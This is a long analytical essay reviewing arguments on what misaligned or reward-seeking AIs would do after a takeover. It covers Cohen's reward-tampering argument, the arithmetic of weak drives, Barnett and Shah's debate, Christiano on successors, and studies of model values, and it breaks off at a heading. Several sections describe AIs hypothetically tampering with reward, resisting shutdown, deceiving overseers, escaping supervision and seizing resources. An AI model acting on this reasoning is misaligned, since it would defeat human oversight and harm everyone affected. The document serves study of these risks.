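An AI that wants its reward to stay high forever wants far more resources. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent which learns its goal from reward can never tell whether the goal is what the reward represents or the reward itself. When people send a large reward to indicate that the world is going well, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

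Their main example uses a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the number it records becomes the agent's reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it drops the hypothesis about the box and sets out to maximise the number the camera records.

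The agent would then seem to need only a piece of paper reading "1" in front of its camera, but someone might take the paper away. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of the argument for general readers, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce such risks a little further. The agent would therefore want to use all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera, and the same reasoning applies to energy beyond Earth.

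In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host asked Cohen why an AI able to defend itself against comets wouldn't change its own code instead, which sounds much easier. Cohen answered that changing the code would not be enough, because people would shut the AI down the next day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that if an AI wants to maximise the sum of its future rewards, its best plan includes preventing anyone from switching it off or undoing its tampering. The mere prospect of tampering therefore gives it a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people.

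Cohen states the assumptions behind his argument unusually clearly:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly convinced that the box, and not the camera, is what counts.
4. It can find a cheap experiment.
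5. It is able to gain the power it needs.

He thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. The theory "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one about a planet, a computer and a simulated game, so the program would never test the second theory. He also says he has designed an agent that violates the second assumption. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, including myopia, where an AI plans only for the near future, but they have concerns about all of them.

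One objection to the whole approach, which the podcast's hosts also raise, is that training an AI with reward need not make it want reward. The same training can produce a kludge or a schemer. So Cohen's argument covers what happens if an AI plans to maximize a signal over the long term, but not how likely training is to produce such an AI.

### How much protection is enough

Cohen argues that if an AI can cut the chance of losing its maximum reward during the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so, whatever else it must give up. This follows if the AI wants only reward, but even a slight desire for something else changes the conclusion a great deal.

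As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the AI's satisfaction with its signal equals the probability that the signal stays at its maximum for ever. Suppose also that protection built from one galaxy fails with probability 10⁻⁹. The AI's satisfaction is then 1 − 10⁻⁹. No probability can exceed 1, so the other 4 billion or so galaxies together can add at most 10⁻⁹.

Now suppose the AI also has a linear desire for keys, like the agent that ignored the chests. Let w be the satisfaction it would get from turning all the remaining galaxies into keys, on the same scale. If it spends a fraction f of those galaxies on extra protection and the rest on keys, its total satisfaction is

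U = P(f) + w·(1 − f)

where P(f) is the probability that the signal survives. Extra protection can raise P by at most 10⁻⁹, and it costs w·f in keys. The AI will therefore never choose a fraction for which w·f is greater than 10⁻⁹, so

f ≤ 10⁻⁹ / w

| Weight of the desire for keys (w) | Largest share of the remaining galaxies that protection can take |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ or less | Possibly all |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
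| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0001% |

With a weight of one millionth on keys, the AI wouldn't accept even a two-in-a-million risk to its signal in exchange for 4 billion galaxies of keys. It would look like a pure reward-seeker in almost any test, yet it would turn at least 99.9% of the remaining galaxies into keys.

The table gives worst cases. If each additional galaxy spent on protection cut the risk of failure a thousandfold, the same AI would stop adding protection after four galaxies, and an AI whose desire for keys was a million times weaker would stop after six. So an AI's weakest lasting drives may affect how cosmic resources are used far more than the reward-seeking that dominates its behaviour on Earth.

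The result depends on the AI's desire for reward being satiable, and it may not be. The magic box's maximum is 1, and the AI in the illustration cares only whether the signal will last. An AI that valued every extra hour at the maximum would want to use every galaxy as fuel, because more stored energy would keep the signal going for longer. Its reward-seeking would be roughly linear, and it would devote no resources to a weak desire for keys. But there is some reason to expect satiable reward-seeking. Many training methods limit how much one very high score can change an AI, and Redwood Research thinks this could produce an AI that cares about its return only up to a point.

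The result also depends on the failure rate, which is invented. An AI might never be nearly certain that its protection will last forever. If using one galaxy for protection left a 1% risk of failure that using the others could remove, another of the AI's drives would need a weight well above 1% to guarantee it most of the remaining galaxies.

Discounting has the opposite effect. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a ship would take at least 2.5 million years to reach it. If an AI discounts future reward by 1% a year, reward that far ahead counts for 0.99²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰, times as much as reward now. Such an AI might fight hard for the Earth and the Sun, but its desire for reward would give it almost no reason to care about other galaxies. Any drive it didn't discount would determine what happened to them.

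An extremely secure AI could also become timid. Cohen notes that once an agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, anything unprecedented starts to look unwise because it might go wrong. Launching machines that would act unsupervised for millions of years seems like a good example. Such an AI might leave most of the universe untouched, which on a scale-sensitive view is about as bad as filling it with fortresses.

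### Why the rest would probably be wasted

If weak drives decide how most of the galaxies are used, someone who expects waste has to explain why those drives would be bad. The usual explanation is that they come from training, which strengthens whatever goes along with a high score. In tasks like programming, that includes drives to pass tests, win graders' approval and finish work. Training strengthens care for others only where it raises the score, and doesn't favor real care where the appearance of care scores just as well.

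A preference for passing tests is harmless in an office assistant. But an AI that kept this preference, and valued each additional passed test as much as the last, might turn galaxies into computers that pass trivial tests forever. This would produce value only by accident, as the mining ships did.

Thorstad thinks that such arguments infer too much from a few odd examples. The agent that hoarded keys was a very simple system, while a modern language model can explain why hoarding them would be a mistake. He argues that no known case of a misdirected goal comes close to the kind that would lead an AI to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment. He also stresses that agents usually have several goals and don't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people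 and the rule of law.

Thorstad argues that AIs are less likely to take over than many people fear, but the comparison here assumes that they already have. If an AI has seized control, either its regard for people's wishes was too weak to stop it, or it believed that it was doing them good. The seizure is therefore some evidence of bad values, though only moderate evidence, as Davidson points out. However, if AIs do have many goals, some of those goals may be decent, and the arithmetic of weak drives applies equally to them.

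Suppose the AI in the illustration doesn't care about keys but faintly wants there to be more happy beings, again with a weight of one millionth. It would still take over to protect its signal, and would then devote at least 99.9% of the remaining galaxies to happy beings. Redwood considers a small-scale version of this possibility, in which a slightly virtuous fitness-seeker does better work once it believes that nobody is about to score or modify it, because its virtue no longer competes with its wish to score well.

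This hope depends on a specific kind of care. An AI might want the people now alive to be comfortable, but a single galaxy would be far more than enough for that. Its kindness, like its need for protection, would then be satisfied, and the remaining resources would go to any linear drive it had. Only a wish to create good lives on a large scale would require billions of galaxies, and in the formula that wish would have to be at least as strong as the AI's strongest taste for keys, tests or anything else without a natural limit. So people who expect waste can grant that the AI would care about humans a little, while doubting that its care would be both unlimited and stronger than its other unlimited drives.

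### What the AI would reflect from

The argument so far assumes that the AI keeps the aims it had when it took over. But some of the people most worried about fitness-seekers think these AIs' aims would be unstable. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepts that reflection may be the main cause of what AIs want. It compares AIs with humans, whose motives were shaped heavily by culture as well as by the selection pressures on our distant ancestors. AIs that share memories and talk to one another could likewise end up with aims far from any that training selected.

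Wanting reward also becomes less clear as a goal once an AI controls the world. Redwood Research asks what a fitness-seeker would make of full control over its reward process, or of the stars. "Score well" is a clear instruction when there is a task and a grader, but after a takeover there may be neither, and the AI would have to decide what it had wanted all along. It would probably notice that its answer would determine much of what happened next, which is a fairly good reason to think carefully.

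Some AIs would have more reason to reflect on their aims than others. An AI that wants to keep its reward signal at the maximum forever has a strong reason not to, because it might come to care about something better and stop guarding the signal. It would think hard about threats to the signal, such as asteroids, but never about whether the signal was worth protecting. An AI that cared only about reward in an episode that has ended has nothing to lose by revising its aims, but it also has no reason to revise them unless some other drive outlasts the episode.

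However, an AI's aims can also change without reflection. Suppose an AI has two weak drives, a wish for its users to do well and a wish for its own influence to last. Only the second gives it a direct reason to leave notes urging later copies of itself to share the same wish. After thousands of copies, the second drive may dominate, even though nobody compared the two and found it better. Redwood expects something like this, because an AI has more reason to preserve long-range goals than short-sighted ones. The process favours drives that lead an AI to preserve them, whether or not those drives are good.

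The circumstances in which an AI starts deliberating could also affect its conclusions. Redwood Research worries about AIs that begin to deliberate after escaping their developers' supervision. Such an AI has something to hide, so conclusions that justify further defiance will be convenient for it. This pressure would ease after a complete takeover, because the AI would have nobody left to deceive. It could then spend millions of years thinking before it sent out any ships, which is longer than any human government is likely to wait.

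Whether that patience would help depends partly on metaethics. If there are moral facts, and any sufficiently good reasoner would discover them and be moved by them, then an AI that started out valuing keys could still arrive at the right view. But an AI might discover what is good and still have no reason to act on it. Training on human writing would give it the relevant concepts, and it could even become the world's leading expert on human morality, yet regard its findings much as an atheist scholar regards the rules of a religion.

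If there are no moral facts for reflection to discover, an agent can only reflect using the drives it already has. A person who asks what she should want tests general principles against her affection for other people and her memories of pain. An AI would test its principles against its own drives. If it only wanted to pass tests and survive, careful thought may lead it to a consistent plan for the universe that contains almost nothing a human would value, even after long reflection. On this view, the AI's reflection leads to a good outcome only if it already cares somewhat about others when it begins.

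## The case that misaligned AIs might do as well as humans

People who expect waste usually compare misaligned AIs with humans who would use the galaxies well. Barnett thinks this overrates humans. In his 2024 essay, he asked what a total utilitarian, who has no special loyalty to her own species, should expect from AIs that don't share human preferences. He found only weak reasons to think such AIs would do worse than humans.

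Aligning an AI changes whose preferences the future satisfies, but a total utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences those are. Alignment matters to her only if it leads to more conscious beings or better lives, either because aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or because they are more likely to create other conscious beings.

### Would the AIs feel anything?

Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare enough for alignment to make much difference to whether AIs are conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in two such different nervous systems, it may well appear in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Many theories of consciousness also support this view. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind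 is conscious of the information it makes available to all its parts at once, and a computer could share information in this way too.

An AI with an odd goal could still enjoy pursuing it. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for another paperclip. If satisfying either desire pleases a conscious mind, a total utilitarian counts the pleasure. A civilisation of AIs that loved making paperclips could therefore contain a great deal of happiness.

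Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who argued with Barnett in the comments, is less sure that AIs would feel pleasure and pain. An animal's brain has to learn while it acts, and pleasure and pain seem to help it learn. In AI training, separate software adjusts the network, which never receives its score as an input. Pleasure and pain may therefore solve a problem that brains have and AIs don't. Shah gives something like this idea about a 20% chance, a number he calls very made-up.

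For a total utilitarian, Barnett's case works only if the AIs are mostly happy as well as conscious. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay about AI successors pointed out that pain may be the simplest way of guiding behaviour, since evolution arrived at it. An AI that needed vast numbers of workers and had no sympathy for them might build them to feel pain, and their lives would make the future worse.

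### How utilitarian humans are

Some humans want to create happy beings, so AIs that share human preferences would presumably create some. Barnett thinks the effect would be small, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which people do less and less, the most common reason for creating conscious beings is to use them, as farmers do when they breed animals for meat.

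Ordinary moral views can even conflict with utilitarian goals. For example, most people want to leave wild habitats alone, so an aligned AI might refuse to cover protected land with data centres that could run huge numbers of conscious minds. An AI that cared less about nature would build them. Barnett also notes that no country he knows of has tried to force its citizens to have more children, although a strict total utilitarian might recommend it.

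Because developers train AIs on human writing, Barnett expects even misaligned AIs to absorb human concepts of what is valuable, and he expects those concepts to shape what they want. He accepts that an AI could understand the concepts without caring about them, but sees little reason to think this training would produce anything as perverse as an obsession with paperclips.

His conclusions differ across the three moral views he considers.

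| Moral view | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Clearly positive if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| Caring mainly about people alive now or soon | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Probably negative if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below 1 in 3 |

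Barnett finds the first and third views most convincing, so he supports useful alignment research but generally not a pause in AI development. In the comments, he gave a probability above 30%, and perhaps above 40%, that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards.

These conclusions concern a gentler kind of AI than the word "takeover" suggests. Barnett calls an AI unaligned if it doesn't share the preferences of its creator or user, even if developers have trained it to be helpful. He compares it to an employee whose goals differ from her employer's but who is still fairly docile and fits into the surrounding culture. He doubts that any single AI will overthrow the world's governments, and expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade. When Shah realised how much ordinary safety training Barnett was assuming, he said he might well agree, depending on the scenario.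 An AI that seizes lasting control against human wishes isn't much like this employee, so Barnett's argument applies less directly to it.

### Happiness for oneself

Barnett replied to Greenblatt that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind. If an AI gives itself an extremely good experience, a total utilitarian should value that as much as if the AI had created another AI and given it the experience. In his view, ordinary consumption already includes people's attempts to be happy, so nobody should treat it as negligible.

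Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create more good lives. A selfish agent who owns a galaxy and is content accounts for only one good life, while an altruist would fill the galaxy with contented beings.

Barnett turned the point about numbers against humans. If alignment makes a small human population extremely rich, a total utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of misaligned AIs, each of them much poorer. A simple formula shows how strong this point could be. Split R units of resources equally among N owners, and let an owner with c units have wellbeing ln(c), so that a life on 1 unit is neither good nor bad. Total wellbeing is then

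W = N × ln(R/N)

The table sets R at 10¹⁶ units. The owners in the first three rows are entirely selfish. In the last row, an altruist chooses the number of beings that maximizes W, which gives each being e (about 2.72) units.

| Who shares the resources | Units each | Wellbeing each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AIs | 10¹³ | 29.9 | 3.0 × 10⁴ |
| 10 billion humans | 1 million | 13.8 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
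| 10¹⁵ AIs | 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3.7 × 10¹⁵ beings, chosen by an altruist | 2.72 | 1 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Without any altruism, the large AI population has almost 17,000 times as much wellbeing as the humans, and the altruist would increase that by only 60%. But if a thousand AIs keep everything for themselves, their total wellbeing is millions of times smaller than the humans'. So the number of beings who share the resources matters far more here than whether they are human.

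Greenblatt wasn't convinced that there would be more AIs than humans in the relevant sense. He thinks current training methods are more likely to produce AIs that want to cause certain outcomes than AIs that want experiences of their own. In that case, even 10¹⁵ AIs might devote almost no resources to their own happiness. The formula also leaves out his main point about deliberate value, because it assumes that everyone turns resources into wellbeing equally well. If the altruist's beings got 100 times as much wellbeing from the same resources, the altruist would produce 160 times as much wellbeing as the large AI population.

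Greenblatt added that if he shared Barnett's expectations, he would be very excited about campaigning for humanity to hand most resources to an AI whose moral views people could agree were broadly reasonable. If both humans and misaligned AIs would create almost none of the possible value, a carefully designed successor would be far better than either. Someone who is indifferent between humans and misaligned AIs therefore still has reason to care what kind of AI people build.

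### Drawing values at random

Shah thought it would be strange if misaligned AIs served total utilitarianism better than humans, because some humans are known to be total utilitarians and nobody knows what misaligned AIs would value. He used a toy model to explain his reasoning.

Suppose humanity's moral concepts allow for a million value systems, and humans hold a random 1,000 of them in equal proportions. We know that one particular system, V, is among the 1,000 because somebody holds it. An AI aligned with humanity therefore gives V a weight of 1/1,000.

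A misaligned AI makes its own random selection of S systems. The chance that V is among them is S/1,000,000. If it is, the AI gives it a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is

(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

The size of the AI's selection cancels out, and V does 1,000 times better if humans stay in charge. Humans have this advantage only because they have already made their draw and V is known to have come up, not because the model makes them wiser or kinder than AIs. Other things equal, anyone who already has values would rather keep them than draw again.

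The assumption that an AI draws at random is hard to accept if developers train it on human writing. Suppose there is a probability q that the AI inherits the human selection, and that otherwise it draws at random. The expected weight of V becomes

q/1,000 + (1 − q)/1,000,000

If q is 1%, the human advantage falls from 1,000 times to about 91 times. At 10% it is about 10 times, and at 50% about twice. Even a modest chance of inheritance removes most of the gap, though humans never fall behind in this version.

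For AIs to do better than humans, a fresh draw would have to favour V more than humans do. Barnett thinks this is quite possible when V is utilitarianism, because creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that a conscious mind might easily hit on. Humans care little about doing this, which suggests to him that their level of concern isn't unusually high. He compared it to building pyramids: humans aren't obsessed with pyramids, so another intelligent species could easily be at least as interested in them. If a fresh draw gave utilitarianism an expected weight of 1/500, misaligned AIs would be twice as good for it as humans.

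Shah wasn't sure how much luck was involved in humans developing utilitarianism. But he thought the reasons some humans are utilitarians probably include empathy and the capacity for pleasure and pain, and that AIs may have neither. A different kind of mind will usually lack a trait that depends on several special features, which is also why he expected AIs to build fewer pyramids than humans.

Barnett replied that AIs probably will feel pleasure and pain, and will at least be able to model other people's feelings, because modeling them is useful. He doubted that sharing those feelings was essential, since explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, who are often described as having less of this kind of empathy. Shah didn't think the comparison worked, because nearly all humans share other people's feelings to some degree, so differences among them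 are weak evidence about a mind that doesn't share feelings at all. Shah seems right. The comparison is anecdotal even for humans, and applying it to AIs stretches it much further.

Barnett also asked why Shah's reasoning didn't apply to children. Nobody knows what the next generation will value, and utilitarianism had little cultural influence 500 or 1,000 years ago. If a new and unpredictable set of values is so dangerous, he argued, people should worry about their descendants almost as much as about AIs.

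Shah agreed that changing values could be a disaster, for example if his descendants came to find glory only in war and in enslaving their enemies. But he expected future people to have values closer to his than misaligned AIs would, because they would share more of his background. Some values are useful in many human cultures but might not be in a culture of AIs. He also expected that people would soon be able to choose their values more deliberately, leaving less to cultural drift.

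Barnett also asked Shah about stranger kinds of newcomers. Shah was broadly comfortable with genetically engineered humans and with human minds running on computers. He was more worried about conscious aliens of human intelligence arriving through a portal than about misaligned AIs of the same intelligence, because people would have less control over the aliens. But the aliens worried him less than misaligned AI in general, because they wouldn't be superintelligent. So his concern is partly about how much power newcomers would have, not only about what they would value.

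Barnett and Shah disagreed less about strict total utilitarianism than their long argument suggests. Barnett granted that there were weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than misaligned AIs. Shah agreed that alignment work might be neutral or even harmful by that standard. But he works on alignment because he expects a world with aligned AI to reflect his own values better, and he isn't sure that those values are utilitarian.

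### Which successors might deserve control

In 2018, Christiano asked whether people should be happy to see AIs flourish on their own terms. Many people feel they should, as parents are happy for children who choose an unexpected life. He thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising profit, or some strange remnant of it, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

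Christiano distinguished whether an AI can suffer from whether it wants good things, which people who feel sympathy tend to confuse. If an AI can suffer, people should treat it kindly. But a being can deserve kindness without being fit to run a galaxy, as is true of many humans. Christiano worried that people who argued for the welfare of AIs would start arguing that AIs should get whatever they want. This could easily happen, because developers will be able to make AIs extremely good at winning sympathy.

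In the comments, Christiano took the same view of accidental value that Greenblatt later defended. He wouldn't expect much good to come of an AI filling the universe with objects, even if those objects turned out to be conscious.

He counted an AI as a good successor only if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that the possibility of misaligned AIs doing something good on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He was very unsure, and said that more thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

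He argued, starting from the golden rule, that some misaligned AIs would be good successors. Most people would be reluctant to wreck a civilisation on another planet even if its inhabitants had nothing to offer in return. An AI that nobody can align may be something like such a civilisation, one that humans have power over only because they got here first.

He then described a deliberately outlandish way of making such an AI. A civilisation simulates a planet like its own until intelligent life evolves there and becomes only slightly less advanced than the civilisation itself. It then shows the simulated people the real world and gives them control of it. Because they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people, they could more easily keep up with any AI they built and would face less danger from it.

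If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's. Christiano thought this shuffle was much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting a new world without giving up its old one, so the simulators should hand over control only to people who would have done the same in their position. If only one civilisation in ten qualifies, they have to run about ten simulations to find one. They might save effort by simulating only the most important decisions. He imagined predicting what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

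To explain why a civilisation might give away a planet to people who can never repay the gift, Christiano drew on updateless decision theory, which recommends acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning one's own position. A civilisation that didn't know whether it would end up giving or receiving would choose a policy of generosity. He thought that even someone who cares only about the effects of her actions should be tempted to give, because she might be in a simulation herself, with somebody watching to see whether she is generous.

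A commenter replied that the test is harder than it looks, because the simulators have to find a civilisation that would also check its own successors. Otherwise, the next handover could put a selfish civilisation in charge. And no civilisation can perfectly simulate one that uses more computing power than it has, so part of the test has to rely on prediction. Christiano thought that anyone able to rerun evolution could learn enough by watching aliens under many conditions. *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, a later essay written partly with GPT-4, raises two further problems: simulated people might pretend to be nice, and they would probably suffer.

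Christiano called the procedure insane, and hopeless as a practical way of making AI. The procedure does support his claim that some misaligned AIs would be good successors. But it gives little reassurance about the AIs that companies are building, because his candidate is a whole evolved civilisation that has passed a test of generosity, while those AIs are shaped by rewards for finishing tasks.

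He thought people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build a misaligned one that would probably be good. People with aligned AI can still hand over control later, but they may never get it back from a misaligned one. Barnett objects that keeping this option open favours the values of the human species for no good reason. Greenblatt notes that the option is valuable only to someone who expects the people in charge to use it well.

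### What language models seem to value

Barnett and Shah disagree about how different AIs will be from humans, and studies of language models provide some evidence. In 2024 Barnett guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human. Researchers have since tested many newer models, but few of their tests come close to measuring how a model would use the resources of a galaxy.

Larger models at least seem to have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ:

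P(outcome 1 over outcome 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability, which is 50% when they are equal. The formula predicted choices more accurately as models got larger, so the larger ones behaved more like agents with a single scale of value. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a similar method on seven models, with outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. It correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that weren't used for fitting. But as its title suggests, a model may rank outcomes consistently without having much drive to bring about the ones it prefers.

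Models also resemble one another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks, and made them perform the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences. They chose the short version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This is some evidence that training doesn't give AIs random values, because 20 random sets of values would be unlikely to agree. But the models could have picked up these preferences from the way companies train assistants, which wouldn't make the preferences morally good.

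How utilitarian a model appears depends heavily on how researchers word their questions. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, they can save the group only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on both problems with various wordings. GPT-4o seemed to reject the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem when asked "Should I...?", but mainly because it was refusing to give advice. When asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge problem, models that reason before answering were more utilitarian than the others, but even these models often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer.

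The details of a case can affect models' moral judgments even more than people's. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers stressed the harm a ban would prevent, people became moderately more favourable to it, while some models completely reversed their preference. But when they stressed a patient's agony in a case of assisted death, people's views shifted and most models' didn't, probably because of safety training. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that discussing dilemmas in groups, rather than answering alone, shifted models towards utilitarian answers in some kinds of dilemma but not others.

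These dilemmas mostly measure the less relevant part of utilitarianism. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts a questionnaire that separates willingness to harm some people for the greater good from impartial concern for everybody's welfare, even at personal cost. Trolley problems mainly test the willingness to harm. Impartial concern would matter much more in choosing who should control the galaxies, and so would a desire to create new happy beings, which neither part of the questionnaire measures.

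Models' actions can also differ from what they say. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested 14 models as agents that carry out tasks, collecting more than 60,000 records of their behaviour. Four of the models also answered multiple-choice versions of the same items, and they showed strikingly different values in the two settings. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that the preferences implied by a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states.

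Stated preferences still carry some information. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to send money to various recipients and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. It also asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between liking and effort was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liking therefore accounts for about 38%, 25% and 18% of the variation in effort (the squares of the correlations), and most of the variation has some other source.

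*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models expressed with the dialogue they then wrote, across 4,941 scenarios. It found a gap between the two, which persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than correcting the reasoning. A few paragraphs of reasoning are far less than a million years of reflection, but the result is a reason not to take a model's thoughtful tone as evidence that it will act on its conclusions.

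None of these studies measures whether a preference is satiable. A model that tries hard to send a charity 0.01 bitcoin might have a preference that a billion dollars in donations would satisfy, or one that would extend to devoting every galaxy to the same cause. The experiment couldn't distinguish these two cases, although they would lead to completely different uses of cosmic resources.

Davidson's warning about averages applies to these studies too. Suppose 99 AIs in 100 care about others and would never seize power, while the hundredth cares about nobody and would seize it at the first opportunity. Researchers who sampled these AIs would correctly report that nearly all of them are kind, yet every takeover would put an unkind one in charge. The studies are more relevant to the future Barnett expects, in which ordinary AIs gradually acquire property and influence by working and trading,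 because those AIs would be much more like the ones researchers test.

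## The case that people in control would not converge on the good either

Barnett's low opinion of humans rests mostly on what they want now. But people who kept control of the future could change their minds, with millions of years and superhuman advisers to help them. If reflection led most of them to the right view of what is good, and they acted on it, their present selfishness would hardly matter. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

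MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would probably either end up with different views of what is good or fail to act on the right one. They think this would be a great loss because few futures come close to the best.

### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

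A future that sounds wonderful may fall far short of the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, all of them happy and free. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary for an online forum, they admit that they intuitively and strongly prefer a guarantee of this utopia to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

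One reason is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors instead of a sum. Suppose, as an illustration, that value depends on how many beings there are, how happy they are, how free they are, how varied their lives are, and how well society treats digital minds. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

| Scores | Average score | Value of the future |
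|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 on all five | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

A civilisation that gets nearly everything right but treats its digital minds badly would be worth less than half as much as one that does only fairly well at everything. Its citizens might never notice the problem, especially if they had designed the digital minds not to complain. If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than 999 out of 1,000 others is worth only 0.48.

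Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen questions that could work like these factors, and many have no safe answer. For example, denying digital minds rights may mean keeping persons as property, but if digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

*No Easy Eutopia* gives a separate argument about views on which value rises in proportion to the resources put to the best use. It says our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Spreading everywhere wouldn't be enough either. There are astronomically many ways to arrange matter, and the best might be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few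 arrangements are even half as good as the best one, achieving most of the possible value would require filling most of the universe with almost exactly the right thing.

The empirical evidence for this is thin. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests the best experiences are much better than the rest, but the survey compares moments in human lives, not the value that different minds could get from the same energy.

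A ceiling on value might seem to make the target easier, since a modest civilisation could then come close to the maximum. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, everything humanity does is a tiny change to the total, and tiny changes along a curve are nearly proportional. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's own contribution, much depends on how the view combines good and bad. It could add up good things and bad things separately, each with its own limit:

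V = f(good) + h(bad)

A small fraction of a very large civilisation could then produce enough bad to reach the lower limit. On one natural version of the view, using one part in 10²² of its resources for bad ends is enough to prevent a mostly great future. Another version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, as in V = f(good − bad). Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this version can be easy to satisfy, but they find it implausible, partly because a slight shift in the balance of good and bad could move a huge civilisation from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

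The premise is fairly persuasive for people who think twice as many good lives are about twice as good. Someone who would still take the common-sense utopia over the gamble has less reason to accept the premise or to care whether people converge. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series, points out that the factors in the product model can't fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe.

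People could still hit even a very narrow target if they aimed at it. The premise only covers what happens when nobody tries much harder than people do today to bring about the best future. Moorhouse points out that the average product rises when its factors become more correlated, even if none of them improves on average. If a single cause set all five factors to the same random score, the average value would be 1/6, over five times higher than if the factors were independent. Widespread reflection could be such a cause if it led people to the right answers and they acted on them.

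### Agreement about means

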